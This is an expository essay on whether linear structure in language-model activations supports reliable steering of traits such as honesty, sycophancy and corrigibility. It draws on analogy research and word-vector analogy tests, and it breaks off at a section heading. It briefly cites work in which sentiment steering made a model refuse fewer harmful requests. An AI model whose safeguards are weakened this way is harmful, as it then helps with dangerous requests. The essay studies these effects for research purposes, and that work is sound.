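# How far linear relational structure in language models supports reliable steering of value concepts

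## Steering vectors, analogy and the question that links them

Activation steering is a method for changing a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. A researcher finds a vector (a list of numbers) that seems to correspond to a trait such as honesty or sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear), and adds it to the model's internal state as the model writes. If the method works, adding the vector brings out the trait and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Steering usually needs less data than retraining and adds little computation.

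The method assumes that a model represents a trait as a single direction, and that this direction means the same thing in every situation. Psychologists and computer scientists had already made a similar assumption about words. In their work, "king" was to "queen" as "man" was to "woman" because the same step led from the first word of each pair to the second. A rival tradition in psychology holds that an analogy matches the relations between things, even if the things themselves look nothing alike. Honesty and sycophancy both depend on relations between what a speaker believes, what a listener wants to hear and what the speaker asserts. The dispute about analogy is therefore relevant to how reliably a steering vector works outside the examples that produced it.

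### Activations, layers and directions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how the model produces each new token. A look-up table turns each token into a vector, often of more than a thousand numbers. The vector passes through a series of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention brings in information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

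An activation is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list it receives. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most steering acts on it. Early layers tend to carry information about grammar and nearby words, while middle and later layers carry more abstract content.

An activation of $d$ numbers is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a direction is a line of movement through that space. To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

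$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 1/64 in size, so a cosine of 0.3 can be far above chance. But a model's activations have large components in common, so a fair baseline has to come from other activations of the same model.

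### Contrastive activation addition

The usual method for making a steering vector comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). They tested it on Llama 2 Chat, a family of Meta chat models that is now several generations old. An earlier method subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of another, which worked for only some behaviours and prompts. Panickssery and colleagues averaged this difference over hundreds of prompt pairs to get a cleaner vector.

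Each pair of prompts starts from one multiple-choice question with two answers. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, one question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. The positive prompt is the question followed by the letter of the corrigible answer, and the negative prompt differs only in ending with the other letter.

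The researchers run both prompts through the model and record the activation at the answer letter. They choose the last position for a reason that *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) spells out: because of attention, the final token's activation contains information from everything before it. Subtracting the negative activation from the positive one gives the pair's offset. The steering vector for layer $L$ is the average offset,

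$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D} \big[a_L(p,c^+) - a_L(p,c^-)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of questions, $p$ is a question, $c^+$ and $c^-$ are its two answers and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$. This is the difference of means: the average over positive examples minus the average over negative ones.

Panickssery and colleagues reason that a constant question cancels out whatever is irrelevant to the trait. This is partly right. The offset of pair $i$ is $d_i = r + s + e_i$, where $r$ is the difference in the trait, $s$ is any other difference that all the positive examples share against all the negative ones, and $e_i$ is peculiar to the pair. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the $e_i$ towards zero but leaves $r + s$ unchanged. For example, activations at the answer position always separate by letter, so if A were the corrigible answer in most pairs, the vector would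 partly encode "A rather than B". A researcher can balance the letters, but balancing is much harder when the shared difference is a tone of voice that comes with nearly every honest example.

To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues first plotted the activations in two dimensions. Positive and negative examples separated about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model the separation appeared abruptly at layer 10. They then added and subtracted the vector at each layer in turn and measured the change on 50 held-out questions. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one.

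During generation, the researchers replace the activation $h$ at the chosen layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

at every token position after the user's prompt. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value subtracts the trait. Large multipliers spoil the text, so the useful range is limited. The formula also adds the same quantity whether the activation already shows a great deal of the trait or none, a weakness that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies as a reason why the multiplier alone does not settle how the steered model will behave.

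Steering often had large average effects on multiple-choice questions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering. Subtracting the corrigibility vector lowered it to 0.45, and adding the vector raised it to 0.83. Scores on a test of general knowledge changed by only a few points. Steering worked less well for sycophancy. Subtracting the vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60.

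In the 7-billion-parameter model, which has its own sycophancy vector, steering did visibly change free text. When a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal and asks for an opinion, the model with the vector added calls the proposal a great idea and praises the variety of sweet treats. With the vector subtracted, it declines to recommend the diet and mentions sugar and fat. These answers could come from a vector that makes the model agree with the user or from one that makes it enthusiastic, because this user was also enthusiastic. A prompt from a gloomy user would distinguish the two, since only the agreement vector would make the model gloomy as well.

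### The hypothesis behind the method

The rationale for steering is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode many concepts as directions that linear operations can read and change. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which stated that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

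The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false. Language models represent the days of the week, for example, as points around a circle, which suits a repeating sequence. The weak version is that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute it, because a defender can always reply that a feature that turns out not to be a direction was never among the "some".

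More exact statements exist. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives one for a binary attribute $m$, following work by Park and colleagues. If $\ell$ is the vector for a context and $\bar{\ell}_m$ is the direction for the attribute, then moving along the direction makes the attribute more probable:

$$\Pr(m=1 \mid \ell + \alpha\bar{\ell}_m) > \Pr(m=1 \mid \ell) \quad \text{for } \alpha > 0.$$

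According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues start from pairs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and make three claims: the offsets of all the pairs lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. These claims coincide under a suitable choice of geometry. The proof covers only the final layer, just before the model turns its activation into word probabilities. But steering works best in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why linear structure is clearer there.

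*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Lee and colleagues similarly ask researchers who claim linearity to specify the model, layer, feature and data. They also ask them to state whether they mean that a linear probe can read the information or that the model uses it to produce its output. A probe can support the first claim without settling the second, which steering experiments are meant to test.

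Even a direction that a model uses may not be enough for control across many situations. Braun lists progressively stronger properties that the word "direction" can imply. The same direction may apply across contexts and languages, moving along it may strengthen the trait by degrees, and it may leave other traits unchanged. A developer who builds an honesty vector from quiz questions and hopes it will produce honest medical advice is relying on the first property, which the weak hypothesis does not imply.

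### Analogy as a match between relations

Psychologists have studied for decades what lets people apply knowledge of one case to another. The most influential account is structure mapping, which Gentner (1983) proposed in *Structure-Mapping* to explain how people understand statements such as "the atom is like the solar system". The familiar side of the comparison (the solar system) is called the base, and the side that needs explaining (the atom) is called the target.

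Gentner's theory depends on the distinction between attributes, which take one argument, as in YELLOW(sun), and relations, which take two or more, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A person who understands the analogy between the solar system and the atom carries over the relations and drops the attributes. They infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. Likewise, in Gentner's arithmetic example, 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

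Gentner distinguishes comparisons by whether attributes, relations or both match. In literal similarity both match, as when an astronomer likens another star system to ours. In analogy the relations match but most attributes do not. In mere appearance the attributes match but most relations do not. For example, a sunflower looks like the sun, but we can infer hardly anything about the flower from how the sun behaves. Gentner grants that such matches can be appealing and locally useful, but thinks their power to explain is sharply limited.

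A sound mapping must also be consistent. Each element of the base corresponds to at most one element of the target, and if one relation maps onto another, the things they relate must map onto each other too. For example, matching the planet's orbit with the electron's requires matching the planet with the electron and the sun with the nucleus. Donvito and Lieto (2026) state both conditions formally in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*.

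Gentner's last principle, systematicity, is that people prefer to carry over systems of relations bound together by higher-order relations such as CAUSE. Such systems let them draw new conclusions about the target. For example, the sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people map only the first relation onto the atom, although the two have the same form. Mass belongs to a system with attraction, distance and orbit, in which a change to one part forces changes elsewhere; if the attraction weakens, for instance, the distance grows. Temperature is not part of that system. Donvito and Lieto give a smaller example, in which the principle favours mapping "Maria is taller than Luisa" onto "Anna is taller than Carla", which preserves a relation, over mapping "Maria is tall" onto "Anna is tall", which preserves only an attribute.

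People often fail to find good analogies unaided. In her survey *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked participants to argue a case by comparing it with films they had seen. When the case resembled a film on the surface, 70 per cent retrieved the film and used it, compared with 30 per cent when only the relations matched. Dependence on surface features is therefore not unique to machines. Gentner adds that surface and relational similarity usually occur together in ordinary life, so a surface match is often useful.

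### Analogy as a parallelogram

Ten years before Gentner's theory, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, had offered a much simpler one. Concepts are points in a space, and the relation between two concepts is the offset between their points. To solve "A is to B as C is to what?", a person takes the step from A to B and makes the same step from C. The ideal answer lies at

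$$I = C + B - A,$$

and the four points form a parallelogram. People should choose whichever available word lies nearest to $I$.

The theory did well on its first test. Rumelhart and Abrahamson used a three-dimensional map of 30 mammals that the psychologist Nancy Henley had derived from people's ratings of how much the animals differ. The axes correspond roughly to size, ferocity and likeness to humans. Thirty-five students solved 30 problems such as rat : pig :: goat : ?, ranking four possible answers. They ranked the animal nearest the ideal point first about 71 per cent of the time, and the farthest one first less than 5 per cent.

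A second, stricter experiment tested whether only the ideal point matters. If so, two unrelated problems that share an ideal point, such as gorilla : deer :: bear : ? and beaver : sheep :: dog : ?, should draw the same choices. The choices were close but not identical. A statistic that would be near 60 by chance alone was 109.7, and without the two worst comparisons it was 84.0 against an expected 54. In a third experiment, students learned about invented animals only from analogies, then judged how similar those animals were to real ones. Their judgments correlated with distances on the map at 0.90 or above.

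Rumelhart and Abrahamson observed that their spatial model of analogy suits words that belong to one category and differ only in their values on a common list of attributes. Rat and pig are such a pair, because the step between them is mostly a change in size. They did not propose the model as a complete theory of analogy, and they asked where the word "animal" would go on a map of mammals. Gentner later turned this limit into an objection, arguing that spatial representations handle the attributes of objects well and relations between objects badly.

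The parallelogram model of analogy returned to prominence when computers began to learn word vectors from large bodies of text, and subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" seemed to give "queen". Later checks found this arithmetic fragile. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths explain in *Parallelograms revisited* that the model is appealing because the length and direction of the vector connecting two points in a geometric space completely describe the relation between them. When they compared the model with human behaviour, it predicted people's favourite answers fairly well, but a rule based on the similarity of individual words did better across the whole range of answers.

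Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) have since defended this theory in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. They gave 846 of the same problems to six language models and asked people to rate the completions. Five of the six models earned higher average ratings than humans had, and closeness to the parallelogram helped to predict which completions people preferred. Much of the models' lead came from a long tail of poor human answers, and the lead disappeared when only the most frequent human and model answers were compared. They conclude that the parallelogram may be a better description of how people judge analogies than of how they produce them. They measured closeness to the parallelogram using a separate set of word vectors, so the results do not show that the language models themselves use parallelograms to reason.

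### Where steering meets the two theories

Contrastive activation addition has the form of a parallelogram problem. Let A be the activation for a dishonest answer, B the activation for the honest answer to the same question, and C the activation in a new conversation. Adding the average of B minus A to C should give D, the activation for an honest version of what the model was about to write. Steering works exactly where this difference is the same, which could be everywhere or only among similar questions.

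Honesty is a hard case for this scheme. On a common understanding, a speaker is honest when they assert something they believe, and lies when they assert something they believe is false. In Gentner's notation, the honest case is ASSERTS(speaker, *p*) together with BELIEVES(speaker, *p*), with the same proposition *p* in both places. Suppose two engineers each write, "The bridge is safe." One has checked the bridge and believes the sentence, while the other has seen the cracks and believes it is false. The two texts are identical, so no attribute of the text can separate the honest engineer from the liar. Sounding honest is an attribute of text, and a competent liar uses the plain words, admissions of doubt and phrases like "to be frank" that contribute to it.

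Sycophancy is also a relation, between what a user wants to hear and what the reply contains. Warmth and exclamation marks, by contrast, are properties of the reply alone.

An honesty direction could still exist. Gentner noted that any relation can logically be rewritten as an attribute by defining a property that holds exactly when the relation does. She set this aside because she was studying how people construe things, but a neural network might represent a relation this way. Adding a fixed vector cannot itself compare a belief with an assertion, but earlier layers might make the comparison and store the result as a direction.

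Lee and colleagues describe a precedent in a small model that learned the board game Othello. Linear probes for white and black stones in the model's activations were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 per cent. Colour is an attribute of a stone, whereas "mine" relates the stone to the player whose turn it is, and the network had stored that relation in linear form. The precedent is encouraging but narrow, since Othello has fixed rules and it is always clear whose turn it is.

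Gentner wrote about human understanding, and Panickssery and colleagues do not draw on her work. Connecting the two literatures is an interpretation, and it is justified only if it yields predictions that experiments can check. Its main use is to distinguish kinds of success that a single average score would combine. The table applies Gentner's categories to a vector built from honest and dishonest answers to factual quiz questions.

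| Kind of match | Attributes of the text | Relation of belief to assertion | New case for the honesty vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Same | Same | An honest answer to another quiz question in the same format |
| Analogy | Different | Same | A software agent reports that its own test failed |
| Mere appearance | Same | Different | A false answer to a quiz question in a frank, careful tone |

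Success in the first row is compatible with almost any account of what the vector contains. The 50 held-back questions that Panickssery and colleagues used belong in that row because they had the same format as the questions that produced the vector. Their free-text tests changed the format, but for most behaviours they reused held-back questions with the answer options removed.

### Four tests

The two theories suggest four tests of a trait direction. The first two measure the geometry of activations, and the last two measure behaviour.

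**Offset agreement** measures how nearly parallel the offsets of different pairs are. A single vector can represent a trait only if the offsets point in roughly the same direction. Braun calls this directional agreement and computes it as the cosine between each offset and the steering vector. Other researchers take the average cosine between the offsets themselves, which gives a different number. For a large set of offsets of equal length, Braun's measure is the square root of the other, so 0.5 on Braun's measure corresponds to 0.25 on the other. High agreement can also come from a large shared surface difference, $s$ in the notation used earlier, which makes offsets parallel just as well as a large $r$ does.

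**Pairing consistency** asks whether offsets between correctly matched items agree more than offsets between shuffled ones. For example, Paris minus France and Tokyo minus Japan can be shuffled into Tokyo minus France and Paris minus Japan. If the shuffled offsets agree just as well, the direction reflects only how capitals as a group differ from countries as a group, not which capital belongs to which country. The test is the nearest geometric counterpart of Gentner's one-to-one correspondence. The steering vector is the average of the differences between pairs, which equals the difference of the averages, so shuffling the pairs leaves it unchanged. It therefore cannot contain any information that depends on which honest answer is matched to which dishonest one.

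**Transfer to cases with a different surface** (the second row of the table) means taking a vector from one kind of example and applying it where the topic, format, style or language has changed but the relation has not. An ordinary held-out test can't separate surface from relation, because the two usually occur together in the held-out examples as well. In the complementary check (the third row), a direction for honesty should respond differently to a sincere answer and to a lie in the same tone, while a direction for frank style should not. A vector can also fail to transfer because the layer or strength is wrong, so a careful experiment first shows that some vector can produce the behaviour in the new setting.

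**Predictable combination** means that the effect of two vectors together follows from the effect of each alone. In the simplest case the effects add up, so a model steered with both an honesty vector and a kindness vector would gently tell a novice writer that the manuscript is not ready. Overlapping directions make the combined effect harder to predict. Braun cites work in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Gentner's solar system example suggests that simple addition may be the wrong thing to expect. In a connected system of relations, changing one part alters the others, and values plausibly form such a system, since whether a remark is kind depends on whether it is true. Interaction between traits is then not a defect, provided that someone who knows the separate effects can predict it.

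## What word-analogy tests measured

Rumelhart and Abrahamson's map covered only 30 mammals. Forty years later, programs could use text alone to place hundreds of thousands of words in a space of several hundred dimensions. The two best known, word2vec and GloVe, start from co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear within a few words of each other, and give similar vectors to words that appear near similar words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues, who created word2vec, reported that word pairs with the same relation have similar offsets in such spaces. For example, "apples" minus "apple" is close to "cars" minus "car". They built a test on this observation, and many researchers took high scores on it as evidence that relations are directions. Steering relies on the same belief, so it matters what the scores measured.

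### The offset test

A question in the test has the form a : a\* :: b : ?, and the expected answer is b\*. For example, if a is "debug", a\* is "debugging" and b is "scream", then b\* is "screaming". The method takes the offset from a to a\*, adds it to b, and answers with the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result:

$$x^* = \underset{x \,\notin\, \{a,\,a^*,\,b\}}{\arg\max}\; \cos(x,\; b + a^* - a).$$

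This method uses Rumelhart and Abrahamson's ideal point, but it measures closeness by angle instead of distance and allows any word in the vocabulary as the answer except the three in the question. The most widely used question set, the Google set, has 19,544 questions in 14 categories, including capitals, currencies, plurals and verb forms. In *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) tested the method with word2vec vectors and a vocabulary of 189,533 words. It answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, whereas a random guess would almost never be right.

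Levy and Goldberg also noticed that the formula has a second reading. If every word vector has length 1, ranking candidates by the formula is the same as ranking them by

$$\cos(x,b) + \cos(x,a^*) - \cos(x,a),$$

because the length of $b + a^* - a$ is the same for every candidate. The winner is therefore the word that is most like b and a\* and least like a. Each term compares two individual words, and none compares one relation with another. The two readings are the same arithmetic, so a correct answer does not reveal whether a shared offset produced it or mere likeness between words.

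The second reading explains some of the errors. For the analogy "London is to England as Baghdad is to ?", the method returns "Mosul", an Iraqi city, instead of "Iraq". It scores each candidate by its similarity to England, minus its similarity to London, plus its similarity to Baghdad. In vectors that Levy and Goldberg built directly from co-occurrence counts, Mosul scores 0.031 − 0.031 + 0.244 = 0.244, and Iraq scores 0.049 − 0.038 + 0.206 = 0.217. Iraq is more similar to England, as expected of another country, but that advantage is too small to offset Mosul's greater similarity to Baghdad.

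Levy and Goldberg also tried a method that uses only direction. It picks the word x whose offset from b is most nearly parallel to the offset from a to a\*, however far x is from b. Accuracy on the Google set fell from 63 to 15 per cent. But on a different test, which involves ranking word pairs that already have roughly the right relation, this method scored 45 per cent and the standard method 38. Offsets therefore carry some information about relations, but not enough to pick one word out of a whole vocabulary.

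### Right answers without the right offset

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how much of the test's success depends on the offset. The test excludes a, a\* and b as answers. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word to $b + a^* - a$ was b in 93 per cent of cases and a\* in another 5 per cent, so the method almost never gives the right answer without the exclusion.

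Linzen then tried methods that ignore or reverse the offset. Returning the nearest neighbour of b, without looking at a or a\*, solved 70 per cent of the plural analogies. Moving from b in the opposite direction to the offset still solved 45 per cent. "Bananas" is so close to "banana" that a step in almost any direction will find it, as long as "banana" itself is excluded. The proper method beat these baselines in every category, though the margin varied widely. The baselines did poorly on superlatives such as "bad : worst", so success there is much better evidence of a consistent offset.

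Another check was to reverse the questions. If the step from a city to its state is always the same, the opposite step should lead back from the state to the city just as reliably. But in most categories, reversing the questions lowered accuracy, by 11 percentage points on average. For US cities and their states it fell from 0.69 to 0.17, and for well-known capitals and their countries from 0.90 to 0.53. The offset method generally lost the most accuracy in the categories where the nearest-neighbour baseline, which uses no offset, also lost the most (correlation 0.72).

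Linzen attributes the fall for US cities to many cities belonging to one state. No fixed offset can represent such a relation perfectly, because if the same offset led from both Chicago and Springfield to Illinois, the two cities would have to be the same point. Factual honesty is also many-to-one, since a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. The many-to-one explanation does not work for capitals, however, because each country in that category is paired with only one capital.

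Overall accuracy can rank sets of word vectors in the wrong order. Linzen trained three sets, using two, five or ten neighbouring words on each side as context. Their overall accuracies were 0.53, 0.60 and 0.58. But the offset method's lead over the nearest-neighbour baseline was 0.42, 0.36 and 0.33, so the vectors with the lowest accuracy gave the strongest evidence of consistent offsets.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same dependence on closeness in a larger and harder collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. Accuracy fell steadily as the distance between the answer and b increased. They also found that the exclusion rule makes some questions impossible to answer correctly. For example, the right answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white",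 which the rule excludes. They also cite earlier work in which a trained classifier recovered relations that the offset method had missed. Vectors may therefore encode a relation even when the test score is low, and a high score does not show that they encode it as an offset.

Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, measured how much closeness and the offset each narrow the search for the answer, in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Finding one word among 400,000 takes 18.6 bits. On the Google set, knowing that the answer is near b supplied 15.3 bits on average, which cut the number of candidates by a factor of about 40,000. The offset supplied another 1.8 bits, a factor of about 3.5. It supplied 5.1 bits for superlatives and only 0.5 for plurals, which agrees with Linzen's baselines. For relations of meaning in BATS, such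 as synonyms and antonyms, it supplied −1.0 bits, so using it doubled the number of candidates. This method favours closeness, because it counts only the information that the offset adds to closeness, but 1.8 bits is still far less than the test's accuracy suggests.

### The parts of an analogy score

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explain these results with a short piece of algebra. Write $o_a = a^* - a$ for the offset that the method borrows from the first pair, and $o_b = b^* - b$ for the true offset of the second pair. Apart from a constant that depends on the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is

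$$(b + o_a)\cdot b^* \;=\; b\cdot b^* \;+\; o_a\cdot o_b \;+\; o_a\cdot b.$$

The term $b\cdot b^*$, within-pair similarity, measures how alike the two words of the second pair are. The term $o_a\cdot o_b$, offset similarity, is the only one that compares one relation with another. The remaining term, $o_a\cdot b$, does not depend on the answer. Fournier and colleagues found that in word2vec vectors, within-pair similarity was large, and offset similarity was positive but almost always smaller.

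A small example in three dimensions shows how the method can succeed with no offset similarity at all. Let

$$b = (1,0,0), \qquad b^* = (0.8,\,0.6,\,0), \qquad o_a = (0,0,0.5).$$

The true offset is $o_b = (-0.2,\,0.6,\,0)$. It is perpendicular to $o_a$, so the first pair's offset doesn't help in getting from b to b\*. Adding $o_a$ to b gives $b + o_a = (1,0,0.5)$, whose cosine is 0.89 with b and 0.72 with b\*, so the nearest word is b. But once the rule excludes b, it picks b\* unless some other word has a cosine above 0.72. The score for b\* comes entirely from within-pair similarity, $b\cdot b^* = 0.8$. Subtracting $o_a$ would give the same two cosines, which is why Linzen could solve so many plurals by subtracting the offset instead of adding it.

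The same algebra gives the condition for b\* to beat b without the exclusion rule. For vectors of length 1, b\* is nearer to the sum than b is when

$$o_a\cdot o_b > 1 - \cos(b,b^*).$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.2 and the left-hand side is 0. If the two offsets are equally long, the inequality reduces to $\cos(o_a,o_b) > \tfrac{1}{2}$, because the squared length of $o_b$ is $2(1-\cos(b,b^*))$. The offsets must then lie within 60 degrees of each other. Fournier and colleagues measured the average cosine between word2vec offsets within each BATS relation. Even for inflections such as "follow : followed", the most regular type, the average was only about 0.3. With offsets this far apart, Linzen's method would be expected to keep returning b, as it did.

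Rogers and colleagues had proposed a different reason, that the offset is usually too short to move b to another word. But Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves and point away from every word in the vocabulary, so a longer step would not solve the problem.

### Shuffled pairs

Weak agreement between offsets might still be more than chance. In a space of 300 dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 is well above what random directions would produce, and Fournier and colleagues confirmed that offsets between randomly chosen words have an average cosine of 0.000. But offsets can agree for a reason unrelated to how their words are paired.

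Words of one class occur in similar contexts, so training puts them in the same region of the embedding space. Offsets from any country to any capital therefore point in roughly the same direction, whether or not the capital belongs to that country. Fournier and colleagues credit this point to a 2018 critique by Schluter.

To separate this effect from the effect of correct matching, Fournier and colleagues defined two scores. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of all the pairs in one relation:

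$$\mathrm{OCS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(o_i,o_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. This is a measure of offset agreement. For the pairing consistency score, they kept the first word of each pair and shuffled the second words, avoiding correct matches. They made 50 such shuffled sets for each relation and compared the cosines between true offsets with the cosines between shuffled ones:

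$$\mathrm{PCS} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{s=1}^{50}\Pr(T > S_s).$$

Here $T$ is the cosine between two randomly chosen true offsets, and $S_s$ is the cosine between two randomly chosen offsets from shuffled set $s$. A score of 1 means that the cosine is always higher for true offsets than for shuffled ones, and 0.5 means that correct matching makes no difference.

The table gives their results for word2vec, averaged over the ten BATS relations of each type.

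| Type of relation | Example | Offset concentration, true pairs | Offset concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency, true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | follow : followed | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | bake : baker | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world | Athens : Greece | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning | clean : dirty | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

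For facts about the world, shuffling the pairs lowers offset concentration only from 0.198 to 0.170, so about six-sevenths of the agreement comes from the separation between classes. Fournier and colleagues also built nonsense relations by joining the first words of one factual relation to the second words of another, as if matching countries with animal sounds. These had an average offset concentration of 0.260, higher than that of the real relations. A researcher who looked only at this measure would conclude that the model represented the nonsense relations better than the real ones.

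Correct matching does matter. Fournier and colleagues tested six sets of word vectors, two of which were the token look-up tables of the language models BERT and GPT-2. Every set scored above 0.5 on pairing consistency for all four types of relation. For inflections, the scores ranged from 0.651 to 0.924, and the highest was for Numberbatch, which draws on a hand-built database of general knowledge as well as text. Numberbatch had solved only 36 per cent of the inflection questions on the standard analogy test, against 69 per cent for word2vec, so the standard test's ranking was again wrong.

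But the scores for meaning were low, ranging across the six sets from 0.513 to 0.674 for facts about the world and from 0.508 to 0.552 for relations such as synonymy. Word2vec's score of 0.559 on facts means that a true cosine exceeds a shuffled one about 56 per cent of the time. Inflection is a narrow change with a regular effect on a word's grammatical context. Honesty and kindness seem more like the relations in the lower half of the table, so the success of "follow : followed" is a poor guide to them.

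### Where the parallelograms come from

The regularities do not depend on neural networks. Levy and Goldberg built word vectors directly from co-occurrence counts and scored analogies by multiplying and dividing similarities instead of summing them. These vectors solved 68 per cent of the Google set, compared with 67 per cent for word2vec. The parallelograms, however imperfect, must already be present in the statistics of text.

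The usual explanation starts from ratios. Suppose that "he" is more common near "king" than near "queen" by the same factor as it is more common near "man" than near "woman", and that the same holds for every other context word $\chi$:

$$\frac{p(\chi\mid\text{king})}{p(\chi\mid\text{queen})} = \frac{p(\chi\mid\text{man})}{p(\chi\mid\text{woman})}.$$

Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences. If the vector for a word lists its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with every context word, where

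$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)},$$

then "king" minus "queen" equals "man" minus "woman" exactly. Word2vec and GloVe produce something close to a compressed version of this list, so they approximately inherit the parallelogram. What remains to be explained is why the ratios should match.

Several explanations of why word analogies work have met objections. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proves which conditions make a set of word pairs form perfect parallelograms. One condition is that the four words of any two pairs lie in a single plane. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) objects that this is unlikely because real offsets are so far from parallel. That paper mainly argues against a theory by Allen and Hospedales, in which the analogy works because "king" and "woman" together paraphrase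 "man" and "queen" together, meaning that the same words surround both combinations.

Fournier and Dunbar checked the theory on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16 per cent of the word combinations the theory needs occurred within a five-word window, yet vectors trained on the same text with the same window performed about as well on analogies as expected. For each combination that did occur, they ranked all possible pairs of common words by how closely each pair paraphrased it. The pair the theory required was typically millions of places down the list.

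A more successful account comes from Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They assume that each word is a list of $d$ yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or not, and that each attribute affects the word's company independently of the others. "King" has the attributes (royal, male), "queen" (royal, not male), "man" (not royal, male) and "woman" (not royal, not male). If $\alpha_i^{k}$ is +1 when word $i$ has attribute $k$ and −1 when it does not, independence means that the probability of two words occurring together is a product with one factor per attribute. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

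$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \delta + \sum_{k=1}^{d}\eta_k(\alpha_i^{k} + \alpha_j^{k}) + \sum_{k=1}^{d}\gamma_k\,\alpha_i^{k}\alpha_j^{k}.$$

Here $\delta$ and $\eta_k$ adjust for how common the attributes are, and $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly attribute $k$ influences which words occur together. For any fixed word $j$, changing one attribute of word $i$ changes the total by the same amount, whatever word $i$'s other attributes are. Going from "queen" to "king" therefore changes the vector exactly as going from "woman" to "man" does.

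The theory also explains an odd finding from 2020. Chiang and colleagues removed from the training text the direct co-occurrences of word pairs that illustrate a relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", and the parallelograms remained. In the theory, a vocabulary with eight attributes has 256 words and a table of 65,536 co-occurrences, and removing every pair that differs only in gender affects just 256 of them. The male component of the vector for "king" comes from how often "king" occurs with all the other words, and hardly at all from how often it occurs with "queen". Korchinski and colleagues repeated the removal with Wikipedia data and found very little loss of accuracy.

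Korchinski and colleagues mention complications in real language, such as words with several meanings ("bank") and attributes that form hierarchies. Their noiseless theory also predicts perfectly parallel offsets, but the measured average cosine is 0.3 at best, so most of a real offset must be specific to its word pair. They show that nearest-word accuracy can stay high despite considerable noise. This is consistent with the test's success, but it makes that success a poor measure of how clean the underlying direction is.

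If their account is right, it also limits what pairing consistency can prove. Suppose that Paris has the attributes (French, city) and France has (French, country). Paris minus France cancels "French" and leaves the difference between a city and a country, as does Tokyo minus Japan. A shuffled offset such as Tokyo minus France also contains the difference between Japanese and French, which points in another direction. The true offsets are therefore more similar to each other than the shuffled ones are, and the vectors pass the test. But they don't encode that Paris is the capital, since Marseille would have the same vector if these were the only attributes. Pairing consistency shows that correctly matched items share something that subtraction removes, which is more than a difference between classes but less than the match between relations that Gentner had in mind.

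### What people produce and what they prefer

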